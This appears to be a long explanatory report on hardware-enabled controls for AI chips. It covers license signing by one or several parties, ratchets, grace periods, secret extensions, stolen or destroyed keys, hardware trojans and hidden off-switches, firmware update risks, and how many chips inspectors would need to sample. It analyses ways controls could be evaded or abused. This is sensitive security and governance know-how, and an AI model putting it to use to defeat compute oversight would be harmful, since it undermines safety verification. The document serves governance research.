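Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, which lets the rules on a chip become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to let owners decline updates. Owners would install only updates that were improvements, so nobody could use an update to add a disable command, shorten an allowance, or make the chip start contacting a server.

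A ratchet keeps every restriction the chip had when it was sold and prevents new ones, but regulators usually want to start with light rules and tighten them if evidence of danger appears. Repairing a loophole also makes the rules stricter, so a cheat would decline the repair.

Aarne and Petrie imagine one situation where a ratchet would suit regulators. After a major AI accident, governments might agree that the danger was real but disagree about its extent. New chips could at first block all large workloads, and later updates could permit particular kinds as researchers showed them to be safe. The first of these chips would go to data centers that run only approved models. Almost all other chips would still be unrestricted at that point, so the change would be less drastic than it sounds.

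A ratchet has no effect on a licensing rule that was there from the start. If the original rules say that a chip stops without a monthly license, the authority can still stop the chip by withholding the license, without an update. A buyer who wants protection from a cutoff therefore needs a chip whose original rules let it run without renewal.

### Waiting before the stop

A grace period after a license expires gives an owner the same kind of warning as a longer license or a larger reserve. It also helps distinguish disconnection from refusal, because a broken connection is usually temporary. If chips run for 60 days after expiry, almost every owner the authority is willing to license will receive a new license file in that time, by courier if necessary, so the chips that stop will mostly belong to owners it has refused. A wartime blockade lasting more than 60 days would be an exception.

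The delay does not help anyone decide whether a refusal is justified. It would let a smuggled chip keep working for about 5 percent of its three-year life after the regulator refused authorization, and the license could not stop a dangerous training run that finished within two months.

A designer could combine the delay with a baseline allowance. The chips would run normally for 60 days and then only in groups of up to 64. A rival state would keep most of its services running however long the dispute lasted. After two months, a smuggler could no longer easily train large models but could still sell access to existing ones.

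### Verification without enforcement

States could also agree on rules and use the chips only to check compliance. In Aarne and Petrie's version, each country's chips produce signed evidence of how it uses them. If a country breaks the rules or stops supplying evidence, its chips keep working, but the other countries retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years with a serious effort. One such scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centers, plus a jointly verified data center that could run checks without exposing secrets.

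An agreement like this gives no country the means to disable another's chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that it would probably be more stable than an agreement that relies on locked chips, even though a country can quit whenever it likes. If one country quits and the others notice, they can respond at once, because nothing restricts their chips either. If every chip had a lock and one country secretly learned to break it, that country could race ahead while the others were still working out how to unlock their own.

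Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two blocs that can either keep an agreement or race. They assume that each bloc values winning the race about 1.5 times as highly as the present balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 percent chance of winning. A 10 percent chance that the race ends in catastrophe may then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

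In this calculation, the present balance scores 1, winning 1.5, losing 0 and catastrophe −1 (the last two scores are only illustrative). Without any risk of catastrophe, breaking away first is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which is better than staying. A 10 percent risk lowers that to 0.9 × 1.13 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so staying is better. The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. It would also change if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in April 2025.

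Verification alone works on governments that have something to lose. It does little against terrorists or smugglers, who would hide their chips and ignore any demand for evidence. A government could also hide chips and claim they were lost, and because some chips really do disappear, other countries would struggle to prove the lie. A lock would keep restricting hidden chips wherever they were.

Countries would also have to decide how to respond when one of them loses contact. An enemy could make a country appear to be cheating by cutting its cables. If the agreement gave that country, say, two weeks to restore contact or admit inspectors before anyone retaliated, an attack on the cables would be less likely to wreck the agreement.

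*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner places a restriction on its own chips for a fixed time, and not even the owner can cancel it early. When the time is up, the restriction ends. No outsider can stop the chips by withholding a signature, because the chips need a signature only to take on a new restriction.

Suppose two countries each bind their chips for 12 months and promise to renew the limits three months before they expire. If one fails to renew on time, the other has three months' notice while the old limits still hold. Neither country has to bind its whole fleet first, since they can take turns binding a small part at a time. This arrangement helps enforce commitments made by governments, but it does not restrain smugglers.

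### The nuclear comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of AI chips with permissive action links, the locks that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Nuclear planners want a weapon to work whenever the proper authority orders it and at no other time. The locks help prevent unauthorized use, but they can also block authorized use. If an enemy kills the people who have the codes or cuts their communications, the weapon stays locked, much as a fail-closed chip stops working when its license cannot reach it.

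Nuclear powers have dealt with this partly by spreading authority to people or machines that might survive an attack. From the 1950s, American presidents secretly allowed some military commanders to order nuclear strikes themselves, partly so that a Soviet attack on the leadership would not paralyze American forces. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, which could send out a launch order if its sensors detected a nuclear strike, even if all the commanders were dead. Both arrangements made weapons more likely to work after an attack, but they also increased the danger of a launch that nobody at the top had ordered.

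The comparison fails because the United States holds the codes that unlock its own weapons, while a foreign government might hold the codes to a chip that someone else has bought. American weapons stationed in allied countries are a closer match, but the host countries do not own them.

An AI chip is supposed to work around the clock, so its owner starts losing money or services as soon as it locks. A nuclear weapon can stay locked on an ordinary day without any loss to its owner, because it is not supposed to be in use.

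Mistakes with chips and nuclear weapons also differ in the harm they do. An unauthorized nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people, which justifies some risk that a locked weapon will fail when its owner needs it. A smuggled chip that runs for an extra month does very little harm by itself, while a hospital may depend on a chip that locks by mistake. Regulators can therefore accept milder defaults for small groups of chips than nuclear planners would for a single bomb. They have more reason to insist on a full stop for clusters large enough to train a model that might be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

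## Who holds the keys

An owner's risk from a full stop depends on who signs the chip's licenses. The signer could be the manufacturer, its government, the buyer's government, the owner, or a group of states. Each could stop different chips and would have its own reasons to do so.

### A single signer

If Nvidia signed the licenses for the Jakarta company's H100, it could cut off thieves, smugglers and customers who broke their contracts. O'Gara and colleagues expect a license provider to act under either national regulation or company policy. Nvidia is American, so a buyer has to assume the US government could order it to stop signing. Nvidia might challenge the order in court, which could protect a buyer during a trade dispute but probably not during a war.

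If the US government signed the licenses itself, it could stop any licensed chip in the world, including those of American companies. This arrangement would provide the strongest enforcement, but it would also create the most dangerous weapon.

Aarne and Petrie also mention that the license could come from the government of the country where the chip is meant to be used. Washington could then no longer stop the Jakarta chip by withholding a signature. Indonesia could disable chips that were stolen, smuggled abroad, or used by companies that broke Indonesian law. But a government that wanted to break a treaty could keep signing licenses for its own chips, and other countries could not make it stop.

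Local keys also make export controls depend on other governments' cooperation. If a shell company in Malaysia shipped 2,400 chips to China, as in the case CNAS describes, a Malaysian authority would have to find out and then choose to stop renewing the chips' licenses. American officials could only ask it to do so. A government could also abuse this power against users at home, as Aarne and Petrie warn. It could switch off a newspaper's computers, for example, so some buyers might feel safer with a foreign signer.

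If the company that owns the chips also holds the key, the lock works only against thieves. The company might keep the key in a hardware security module at another site and issue its own licenses every week. No government could use this arrangement as a weapon, but it does not restrain the owner.

| Who signs | Whom the signer can stop | Who could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Thieves, smugglers and any customer | The manufacturer, or its government by legal order |
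| Manufacturer's government | Thieves, smugglers and any owner at home or abroad | That government |
| Buyer's government | Thieves, owners in that country, and chips smuggled out of it | That government, against its own citizens |
| Owner | Thieves | A disloyal employee |
| Group of states | Anyone whom enough members refuse to license | Any alliance with enough members |

Control of a chip depends on which public key it contains, so someone has to install the local key. Petrie's embedded design builds the key into the circuit, which prevents anyone from setting it wrongly later. Giving each country its own key would then require a different version of at least one photomask, the stencil that prints a layer of the chip. Writing the key into antifuses after manufacture would be cheaper, but the buyer would want to watch it being done. If the chip stores the key in firmware, whoever holds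 the firmware signing key could bypass the local key.

### Requiring several signatures

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that chips accept a firmware update only if k of n parties have signed it, so that no party can impose restrictions alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* extends the idea to licenses. The chip holds n public keys and accepts a license with at least k valid signatures.

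If a chip requires signatures from k of n signers to renew its license, forging a license takes k stolen keys. Blocking renewals takes n − k + 1 refusals or destroyed keys, because that leaves only k − 1 signers able and willing to sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each extra signature the chip requires makes forgery harder by one key and a shutdown easier by one refusal.

With five signers, the numbers are:

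| Signatures required (k) | Keys needed to forge a license | Refusals or destroyed keys needed to stop renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The middle row is by far the safest against theft and accidents. Suppose each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are unrelated. The chance that thieves get enough keys to forge a license is almost 10 percent when k is 1 and less than 1 in 10,000 when k is 3. If each key also has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance that renewals stop is almost 10 percent when k is 5 and less than 1 in 10,000 when k is 3.

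Governments, however, do not refuse independently. If the five signers include the United States and two close allies, and a license needs three signatures (k = 3), those three can refuse every license for Chinese chips and still license their own. A buyer therefore has to consider which signers are allied, not just how many there are.

Suppose a license needs signatures from *k* of *n* signers. An alliance holds *a* of the signers, and all the others are willing to sign for the country under threat. The alliance cannot cut that country off if *k* is at most *n* − *a*, and it cannot license its own rule-breaking if *k* is greater than *a*. Both conditions can hold only if the alliance has fewer than half the signers. With five signers, *k* = 3 satisfies both conditions for an alliance of two, but no value of *k* does for an alliance of three.

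Two hostile blocs with one key each face the same problem. If one signature is enough (k = 1), each bloc can license itself even if the other objects. If both are required (k = 2), each can shut the other down by refusing to sign. Adding a neutral third signer and requiring any two of the three signatures would solve the problem in theory, but the neutral party would then decide every dispute.

The rules for changing the list of signers matter as much as the number of votes an update needs. Under the 2024 proposal, each update can change both. If three votes out of five are enough, three signers could approve an update that removes the other two. A chip could require unanimous approval for changes to the list, but then a signer that lost its key could not approve its own replacement unless it had kept a separate recovery key.

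### When any one signature is enough

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of a set of major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Disabling a chip would then require all of them to refuse. If China held one of the keys, Washington could not disable Chinese chips by withholding licenses, in peacetime or in war.

The drawback is that China could always issue its own licenses. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, Beijing or Washington could break the limit and keep signing licenses for the chips involved. Licensing would still work against thieves and smugglers whom no member wanted to help. But it would not stop someone from smuggling chips into China for its government, so it could not enforce today's American export controls.

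Enforcement against everyone else would be only as strict as the most lenient member. If smugglers took chips to a country under sanctions, one friendly signer could keep those chips running. An American developer whom Washington had refused could apply to Beijing. Chips that accept only their home government's signature prevent this last problem, but they leave a small country's companies with no other signer to ask if that government refuses them.

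A single-signature rule also makes it harder to reassure other governments about missing chips. If any member can sign a license alone, every member, including the one under suspicion, has to prove that it has not licensed those chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds that proving an update was never signed would take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key, and the same is true of licenses.

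This is still the most reliable form of shared control for a country that fears being cut off, because it does not depend on a neutral party, a promise or the length of a license. Other governments might accept or reject it depending on whether they want the mechanism for catching criminals or for restraining one another.

### One threshold for new rules, another for old ones

In Aarne and Petrie's main scheme, a few major states or blocs approve the rules that a chip enforces, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the chip at assembly. Changing the rules takes every approver's signature. Each version of the rules expires after about three months, and the chip then locks unless it has a new version or an extension of the current one. A majority of approvers can sign an extension or, in the simplest form of the scheme, any one of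 them can.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller countries that share one key. Version 1 expires on April 1, and China announces that it will not sign version 2 unless the United States drops its export controls. The hostage problem arises because, without a way to extend version 1, every chip in the system would lock that day. China's chips would lock too, so its threat would be most believable if it needed its chips less than the others needed theirs.

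The extension rule prevents any one approver from stopping the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, the United States can sign an extension of version 1 and its chips keep running. The number of signatures required, k, is 3 for new rules and 1 for extensions, so any one approver can block a new restriction, but the chips stop only if all three refuse to sign an extension.

Requiring unanimity also has drawbacks. The rules can never be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and each additional approver slows agreement, which matters when AI is changing quickly. Smaller states may see little reason to join a system run by a few large ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a collective key.

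Aarne and Petrie also consider ordinary voting, in which states have different numbers of votes and even a large multinational company might negotiate a vote for itself. A major state would then want enough votes to block a change by itself. If there are n votes and a change needs k of them, Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block it at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. For example, if a change needs 3 of 5 votes, the other 3 votes can outvote a state with 2, so the state needs 3 to block it.

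### Secret extensions

Allowing one approver to extend the old rules creates a new way to cheat. Suppose researchers discover a serious danger, and all three approvers sign a stricter version 2. One of them then secretly signs an extension of version 1 and sends it only to a hidden data center. The chips there cannot detect that version 2 exists, so they accept the genuine signature and keep running under the old rules while everyone else follows the new ones.

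The harm depends on how long this lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which considers a verified US-China pause in AI development, argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. An approver that could renew its extension every three months could keep the hidden data center running for years. Designers could limit the damage by making chips reject a second consecutive extension from the same approver. That would cap the extra time at three months and give the approvers that long to settle a deadlock.

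Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies and find a weakness in each. Requiring a majority of approvers makes secret extensions harder, but with three approvers, two could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third met their demands. Some people might welcome this, since the two could use the threat to insist on more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

Chips with rollback protection could also report which version of the rules they are running, which would expose a secret extension on any chip that reported. But a government could explain the missing reports from chips in a hidden data center by saying the chips had been lost in transit.

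The most ambitious remedy is to lock each approver's private key inside a secure processor that numbers and dates everything it signs and refuses to sign two sets of rules for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, including how to handle backups, which looks awkward. An approver needs copies of its key in case an enemy destroys the original, but two devices with the same key could sign conflicting rules unless they shared a single record of past signatures. The other approvers would also want to be present when the key was created, to make sure nobody kept an extra copy.

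### Two blocs that can switch each other off

Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing by refusing to license it. They do not expect either bloc to do this regularly. The threat would give a lagging bloc leverage over the leader, as a veto over updates would. They call the result a less explosive variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

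There is a good argument that such a standoff would be stable. A bloc that loses its AI chips can still retaliate, because it only has to stop signing. An attacker cannot prevent retaliation by destroying the other bloc's signing keys, because that would stop the attacker's own renewals. Striking first also gains little time. If both blocs use 90-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, and one stops signing two days before the other, the difference between their losses is about 2 percent of a fleet.

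But countries with equal power to refuse may still face unequal losses. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's chip count attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 6 percent, to China. China may have more, because hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

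Suppose the blocs are unequal. Bloc A has 15 million chips that all need bloc B's signature. Bloc B has 1.5 million chips, of which a million need A's signature and 500,000 were made by B without a lock. If both refuse to sign, A loses all its computing, which was ten times B's, while B keeps a third of its chips. B would therefore have strong reason to refuse on the first day of a war. Knowing this, A would have reason to look for a way around the lock, or to hoard licenses, long before a war began.

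Locking the same share of each fleet removes part of the problem. If 80 percent of each side's chips need the other's signature and both refuse to sign, A is left with 3 million working chips and B with 300,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so B does not gain on A by disabling both fleets. But the bloc whose army, hospitals and companies rely more on AI suffers more from losing 80 percent of its chips. A government that can fight its war without AI might gladly accept the exchange.

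Negotiators would have to compare how many working chips each side would have left after a shutdown and how badly it needed the ones it lost. Only the first is easy to count. Dependence would also shift every year as each country bought chips and put AI to new uses, so terms that were balanced at first could be badly lopsided three years later.

The leader might not agree to any of this, because China cannot switch off American data centers today and a mutual veto would require the United States to put a Chinese public key into its own chips. Aarne and Petrie's model of racing and cooperation gives a rough idea of when a leader might accept. With the same scores as before (1 for the present balance and 1.5 for winning), a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning a race that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would value racing at 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.98, slightly less than an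 agreement worth 1.

A mutual veto makes the agreement worth less than 1 to the leader, because the leader could lose most of its computing in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. A reduction of only 0.03 would make racing the better choice. The lagging bloc could offer concessions to make up the difference, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, but it would then be giving something up for a veto that it wanted as leverage. The numbers are illustrative, and a leader who feared catastrophe more would accept much more exposure.

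The ability of two blocs to disable each other's chips is therefore stabilizing only if they depend on those chips to a similar degree, and the United States and China do not appear to. When their dependence is unequal, this ability mainly gives the less dependent bloc a way to coerce the other. The Starshield limits show how readily a government may use control over a service to win a dispute about something else.

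A narrower veto would be less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie mention one that covers only training runs that push the frontier, or large new deployments of existing models. A refusal would then deny the other bloc a future model and leave its hospitals and armies with the AI they already had. But a narrower veto is harder to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that approval of individual workloads is 2 to 5 years away. It also warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, so each bloc might have to show its rival the secrets it most wanted to protect.

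### Stolen keys

A country outside the group, or a criminal gang, could attack the keys even if it held none of them. Besides hardware security modules and batch keys, Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several independent parties and strictly controlling access to the rooms where the keys are kept.

Requiring several signatures limits the damage from a stolen key. If a chip needs three signatures out of five, a thief with one key cannot license it, and the signers have time to replace the key. If the chip needs only one signature, the thief can license any such chip in the world and sell the licenses to smugglers. The signers could send out firmware with a new public key, but a smuggler with a supply of forged licenses would not install it. A public key built into the circuit cannot be replaced, so those chips would be free of the signers' control for as long as they lasted.

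A thief can also use a stolen key to frame its owner. Under the extension rule, a saboteur who stole one approver's key could sign an extension of the old rules and leak it. The other approvers would see what looks like proof that the victim cheated. The victim would say its key had been stolen, but a guilty approver would make the same claim. A secure processor that records everything it signs could help clear an innocent approver, provided the thief had copied the key rather than used the processor itself.

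An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which every chip contains, without having to break in. Petrie suggests mixing blocks that use different signature methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers, and adding a few that use no cryptography. Each block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. The block randomly selects about 50 of the bits, and a valid license must contain them.

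Those blocks protect against a mathematical breakthrough, but the authority must guard a large secret. If each chip had 1,000 blocks, the records for 100,000 chips would fill 125 gigabytes. The blocks also complicate shared control. Any signer with a full copy of the records could answer them alone, so the group would have to divide the records among its members.

### Destroyed keys

Petrie warned that if an attacker destroyed every copy of a single authority's key, the chips would stop once their licenses and reserves ran out. Those with the public key built into the circuit would never work again. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different parts of the world, in addition to the security modules and physical controls. Each backup makes it harder to destroy every copy but gives thieves another place to steal the key, which is one reason to encrypt the backups.

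When all five signatures are required, a saboteur needs to attack only the worst-guarded signer. A country with few AI chips of its own could destroy that signer's keys and halt the computing of every great power, and each might blame another. A signer could also disguise a refusal to sign by destroying its own keys and claiming it was attacked.

The chips could be designed to need fewer signatures the longer they go without a valid license. A chip might require five at first, four after 60 days, and three after another 60. It would have to keep running in the meantime, on a reserve or a baseline allowance, and it would need a clock that the owner could not change. One signer could then delay a license but not block it, whether by refusing to sign or by losing its key. However, a rule-breaker could also get a license after 60 days if four signers were willing to help.

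Giving each batch its own key limits the damage if a key is destroyed, as well as if one is stolen. In the earlier example of 20 equal batches, destroying one key stops 5 percent of the chips. But if each country's chips form their own batches, destroying the keys to one country's batches would shut down all of its chips and no one else's.

Mixing the batches spreads the loss, so every owner loses about 5 percent of its chips. If each copy of a model ran on eight randomly chosen chips, about 34 percent of the copies would lose at least one chip, though operators could rebuild many of those copies on the remaining working chips. Mixing also makes it hard for a smuggler to collect chips from a batch whose key has leaked. Aarne and Petrie recommend it for a similar reason, to keep a buyer from acquiring a whole batch compromised in the factory.

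Giving each batch of chips its own key is easy if the public key is stored in firmware or antifuses. If the key is built into the circuit, every batch needs its own version of the photomask, so a manufacturer would probably make fewer, larger batches.

### What remains undesigned

The cryptography of shared signing is relatively easy, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* already gives pseudocode for a chip that checks whether at least k of n signers have approved. But in April 2026 Ansari found no detailed design for how several jurisdictions would share the authority to disable chips. He also found no prototype for the related idea of joint approval of training runs, which he rated "speculative", the lowest of his four feasibility ratings. His open questions include who manages the keys, what happens when a signer does not respond, how signers are chosen, and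 how much delay the approvals add.

Later work has not closed the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison of treaty proposals considers only technical feasibility, not institutions or conflicts over sovereignty. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme examine in more detail how a group might decide whether to issue a license. They treat whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, and suggest that a set of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent could hold the key.

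In one scheme, people affected by an AI agent spend credits for or against letting it run for another period. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small supporters can outweigh one rich opponent. Five people who spend 4 credits each score 100, while one person who spends 36 credits scores 36. If support is high enough, the agent's chips get a license, up to a safety limit that the voters cannot raise.

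The scheme is meant for agents that serve a definable community and can do only reversible harm, not for nuclear powers in a crisis. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic risks and assume that somebody has already checked that each voter is a different person.

One feature would carry over, however. Their agent needs more support to start than to continue. A group of five states could likewise require four signatures for a chip's first license and two for each renewal. Two refusals would then block a new cluster, but stopping chips already in use would take four. An alliance of three could slow a rival's growth but not shut down its existing fleet. The weakness is that if a smuggler got a first license through a shell company, any two lenient signers could keep those chips running.

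## Checking that no hidden off-switch exists

Rules about licenses and keys have no effect on a circuit that can stop a chip without checking for a signature. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware trojan. According to *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the US Department of Defense first discussed the danger publicly in 2005. The paper's first example of what a trojan could do is a kill switch.

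A spy at the factory, or someone who intercepted the design files on their way there, could add a hidden off-switch without the manufacturer's knowledge. The manufacturer could also put one in the design or in a later firmware update. The update is the easiest of these methods, because the manufacturer can wait until a dispute begins and then send it to chips that the buyer has already inspected.

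### The firmware signing key as a master key

Whoever holds the firmware signing key can replace a license key stored in firmware. If Indonesia signed the licenses for the Jakarta company's H100, Washington could order Nvidia to release firmware version 9 with an American key in place of Indonesia's. Rollback protection would then prevent the company from returning to version 8, so installing that one update would permanently give Washington control of the chip.

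Building the license key into the circuit would prevent this substitution, but firmware also starts the chip and manages it while it runs. A new version could keep the chip from starting, even with a valid license. Local license keys therefore protect an owner only if the owner can also inspect, delay or refuse updates.

Delaying updates is the easiest of these to arrange. An owner could install each update on a few servers and wait 90 days before installing it on the rest. The test servers might not reveal a switch that needs a trigger, but the wait would keep any update written during a three-week crisis off the other servers until the crisis was over. The manufacturer's government would have to plant the switch in advance, without knowing when it would need it.

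The chip could require a second signature on each update, from the owner or the owner's government, so that they can reliably refuse updates. A veto over updates is much safer than a veto over licenses, because a chip that doesn't get an update keeps running on its old firmware, unless that firmware expires.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further and suggests revoking the manufacturer's key, so that a party the inspectors trust can approve firmware instead. That party could reject bad firmware, but it would struggle to write updates without Nvidia's source code and engineers.

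Refusing updates leaves known flaws unrepaired. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for checking firmware at startup. The count does not cover AI chips or show how many of the flaws were serious. But if AI chips have flaws at a similar rate, an owner who froze the firmware for a year would be running chips with dozens of known flaws. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. An owner who refused updates for fear of a hidden off-switch might therefore let attackers stop the chips through one of these flaws, without needing a key.

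An isolated military cluster can put off security fixes longer than a cloud company whose customers run their own programs on its chips. For everyone else, the best compromise is probably to have the manufacturer release each security fix separately, with its source code. Reviewers could then read a few hundred changed lines in days, instead of trusting a new version that fixes a flaw and changes the license rules in the same file.

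### Open designs and reproducible firmware

Most chip designs and firmware are secret, so reviewers cannot inspect them. OpenTitan and Caliptra, by contrast, are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small security circuit that checks a chip's firmware before the rest of the chip starts. Aarne and Petrie consider them promising models, and perhaps usable components, for a chip that rival states could trust. They expect commercial security designs to be weaker, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and buyers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is.

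An open root of trust is only a small part of an AI chip. Nearly all of the H100's circuits are secret, and any of them could contain an off-switch. The published circuit could also be a decoy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would have to confirm that the open root of trust does its job in the finished chip.

A reproducible build is the firmware equivalent of an open design. The manufacturer publishes the source code and the exact tools for turning it into a firmware file. Anyone who uses them should get the same file, bit for bit, apart from the signature. If the Jakarta company's engineers build version 9 themselves and their file differs from Nvidia's in any other way, they know Nvidia's file contains something they have not read.

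The engineers still have to confirm that the chip is running the file they checked. The chip itself usually reports which firmware it has loaded, but malicious firmware could falsely report a clean version. The first code to run at startup is the most important to check, because if it is malicious, it could compromise everything that runs after it. Manufacturers often burn this code into the chip permanently, so checking it may require taking some chips apart and reading the memory under a microscope.

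Reading a design doesn't always expose a deliberate weakness either. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency subtly weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were public. They suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together from scratch and make each other justify every choice. An engineer who wanted an odd constant or a spare circuit would need a reason the other side accepted. This would be slow, so it seems realistic for a small security processor but not for a whole AI chip, which manufacturers replace every year or two.

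### How many chips to examine

Even if every reviewer approves a design, the factory may build something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors review the designs and then check a few randomly chosen finished chips against those designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in a thousand and imaging at least some of those in detail.

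If inspectors examine a fraction p of all chips, each altered chip has a chance of 1 − p of escaping. The chance that all m altered chips escape is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1/1000 and m = 1000, the chance that at least one altered chip is examined is about 63 percent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, although in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the chance that no altered chip is examined.

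The table applies the formula to a fleet of 100,000 chips.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one if inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they examine 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 144 | 13% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 50,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a saboteur who wants to stop half of a country's computing, because that requires tens of thousands of altered chips. It works much less well against one who wants to disrupt a single training run. Stopping one chip every ten minutes would nearly halt a large run, and doing that for a day would take only 144 altered chips. A one-in-a-thousand sample would probably miss all of them. Examining one chip in a hundred would probably find at least one altered chip, but if the examination destroys the chips, the owner would lose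 1,000 of them.

Allocating chips to buyers at random forces a saboteur to alter more of them. Suppose a country buys a tenth of a factory's output, and a saboteur wants 1,000 altered chips in that country's data centers. The saboteur would have to alter about 10,000 chips, rather than the 1,000 it would need if it could choose where they went. Testing one chip in every thousand would then almost certainly find an altered one. About 9,000 of the altered chips would go to other customers, perhaps including companies in the saboteur's own country. Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips at random to several testing sites, so that bribing the staff at one site would not be enough.

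Random allocation is impossible if a manufacturer makes a model for only one country. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules, and Chinese regulators suspected it of containing a back door. When every chip of a model goes to the same country, a saboteur can alter all of them without affecting anyone else. A cautious buyer should therefore prefer the model that everyone else uses, including the manufacturer's own government.

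The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each alteration, the 63 percent would fall to 39 percent. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a saboteur would probably make the same change to every altered chip. A method that could not detect the change in one chip would not detect it in the others. Inspectors would also miss a switch in the approved design, because every sampled chip would match that design and be certified.

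### What microscopes and software can find

The best public test of imaging is still by Puschner and colleagues. One team created 40 small mismatches between four real chips and their design files. A second team ground away the backs of the chips, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the files. The second team had to find the 40 mismatches among 3.4 million cells, the standard building blocks of a circuit.

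The second team found 37. The three it missed were all on the newest of the four chips, a 28-nanometer chip with the finest features. On that chip, the software also wrongly flagged 360 cells, which a person could check by eye. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original design was clean, so their method could not have found a switch that the designer had put there.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same pictures to see whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Their improved software caught all 40 mismatches. But the first team had chosen its changes largely at random, and a skilled saboteur would choose cells that look alike. In all four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different jobs but look identical, or nearly so, from behind. Their method could not tell apart five such pairs in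 the 28-nanometer chip. They designed, but did not manufacture, processors in which swapping a few of these cells disabled a basic security check.

Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help, because the cells are too similar. But designers can avoid using the lookalikes. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the five pairs from their 28-nanometer design, the circuit grew by only 0.013 percent, and the effects on speed and power were similarly small. Inspectors could then see a swap, because the replacement cell would look different. Buyers could require this in their contracts at almost no cost. However, Dorschel and colleagues examined only four sets of cells, and they expect newer generations to contain more lookalikes.

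AI chips are several generations newer and hundreds of times larger than the chips in these experiments. Photographing just under one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years for the main die of an H100, which covers 814 square millimeters and has much finer features. Inspectors could use many microscopes at once, or scan only certain parts, such as the security module, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests. But a partial scan can only show that the license circuit is genuine, not that the rest of the chip has no off-switch.

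Electron microscopy also destroys the chip, so no chip put into use has been imaged this way. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds no known way to image a leading-edge chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. X-rays may eventually help. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, made a three-dimensional X-ray image of part of a much older, 130-nanometer chip in just over 10 hours. The part was about 1,200 cubic micrometers, and at that rate one square millimeter of the same circuitry would take about three years. They think they could have imaged the part in under two hours, which would reduce the time for a square millimeter to less than eight months.

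The image made by Fonseca and colleagues resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometers, which is too coarse for a modern AI chip. Researchers have reached 4 nanometers only with synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building. Fonseca's team also had to grind its sample down to a few micrometers of wiring before imaging it, so even this method would not leave the owner with a usable chip.

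Reviewers can search the chip's design file for suspicious circuits instead of photographing the chip. This is the only method here that might catch a switch in the approved design. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, found that the usual tests make software for this search look much better than it is, although its published scores are often excellent. The standard test collection includes several trojans inserted into the same few circuits, so a program may be trained on one version of a circuit and tested on another.

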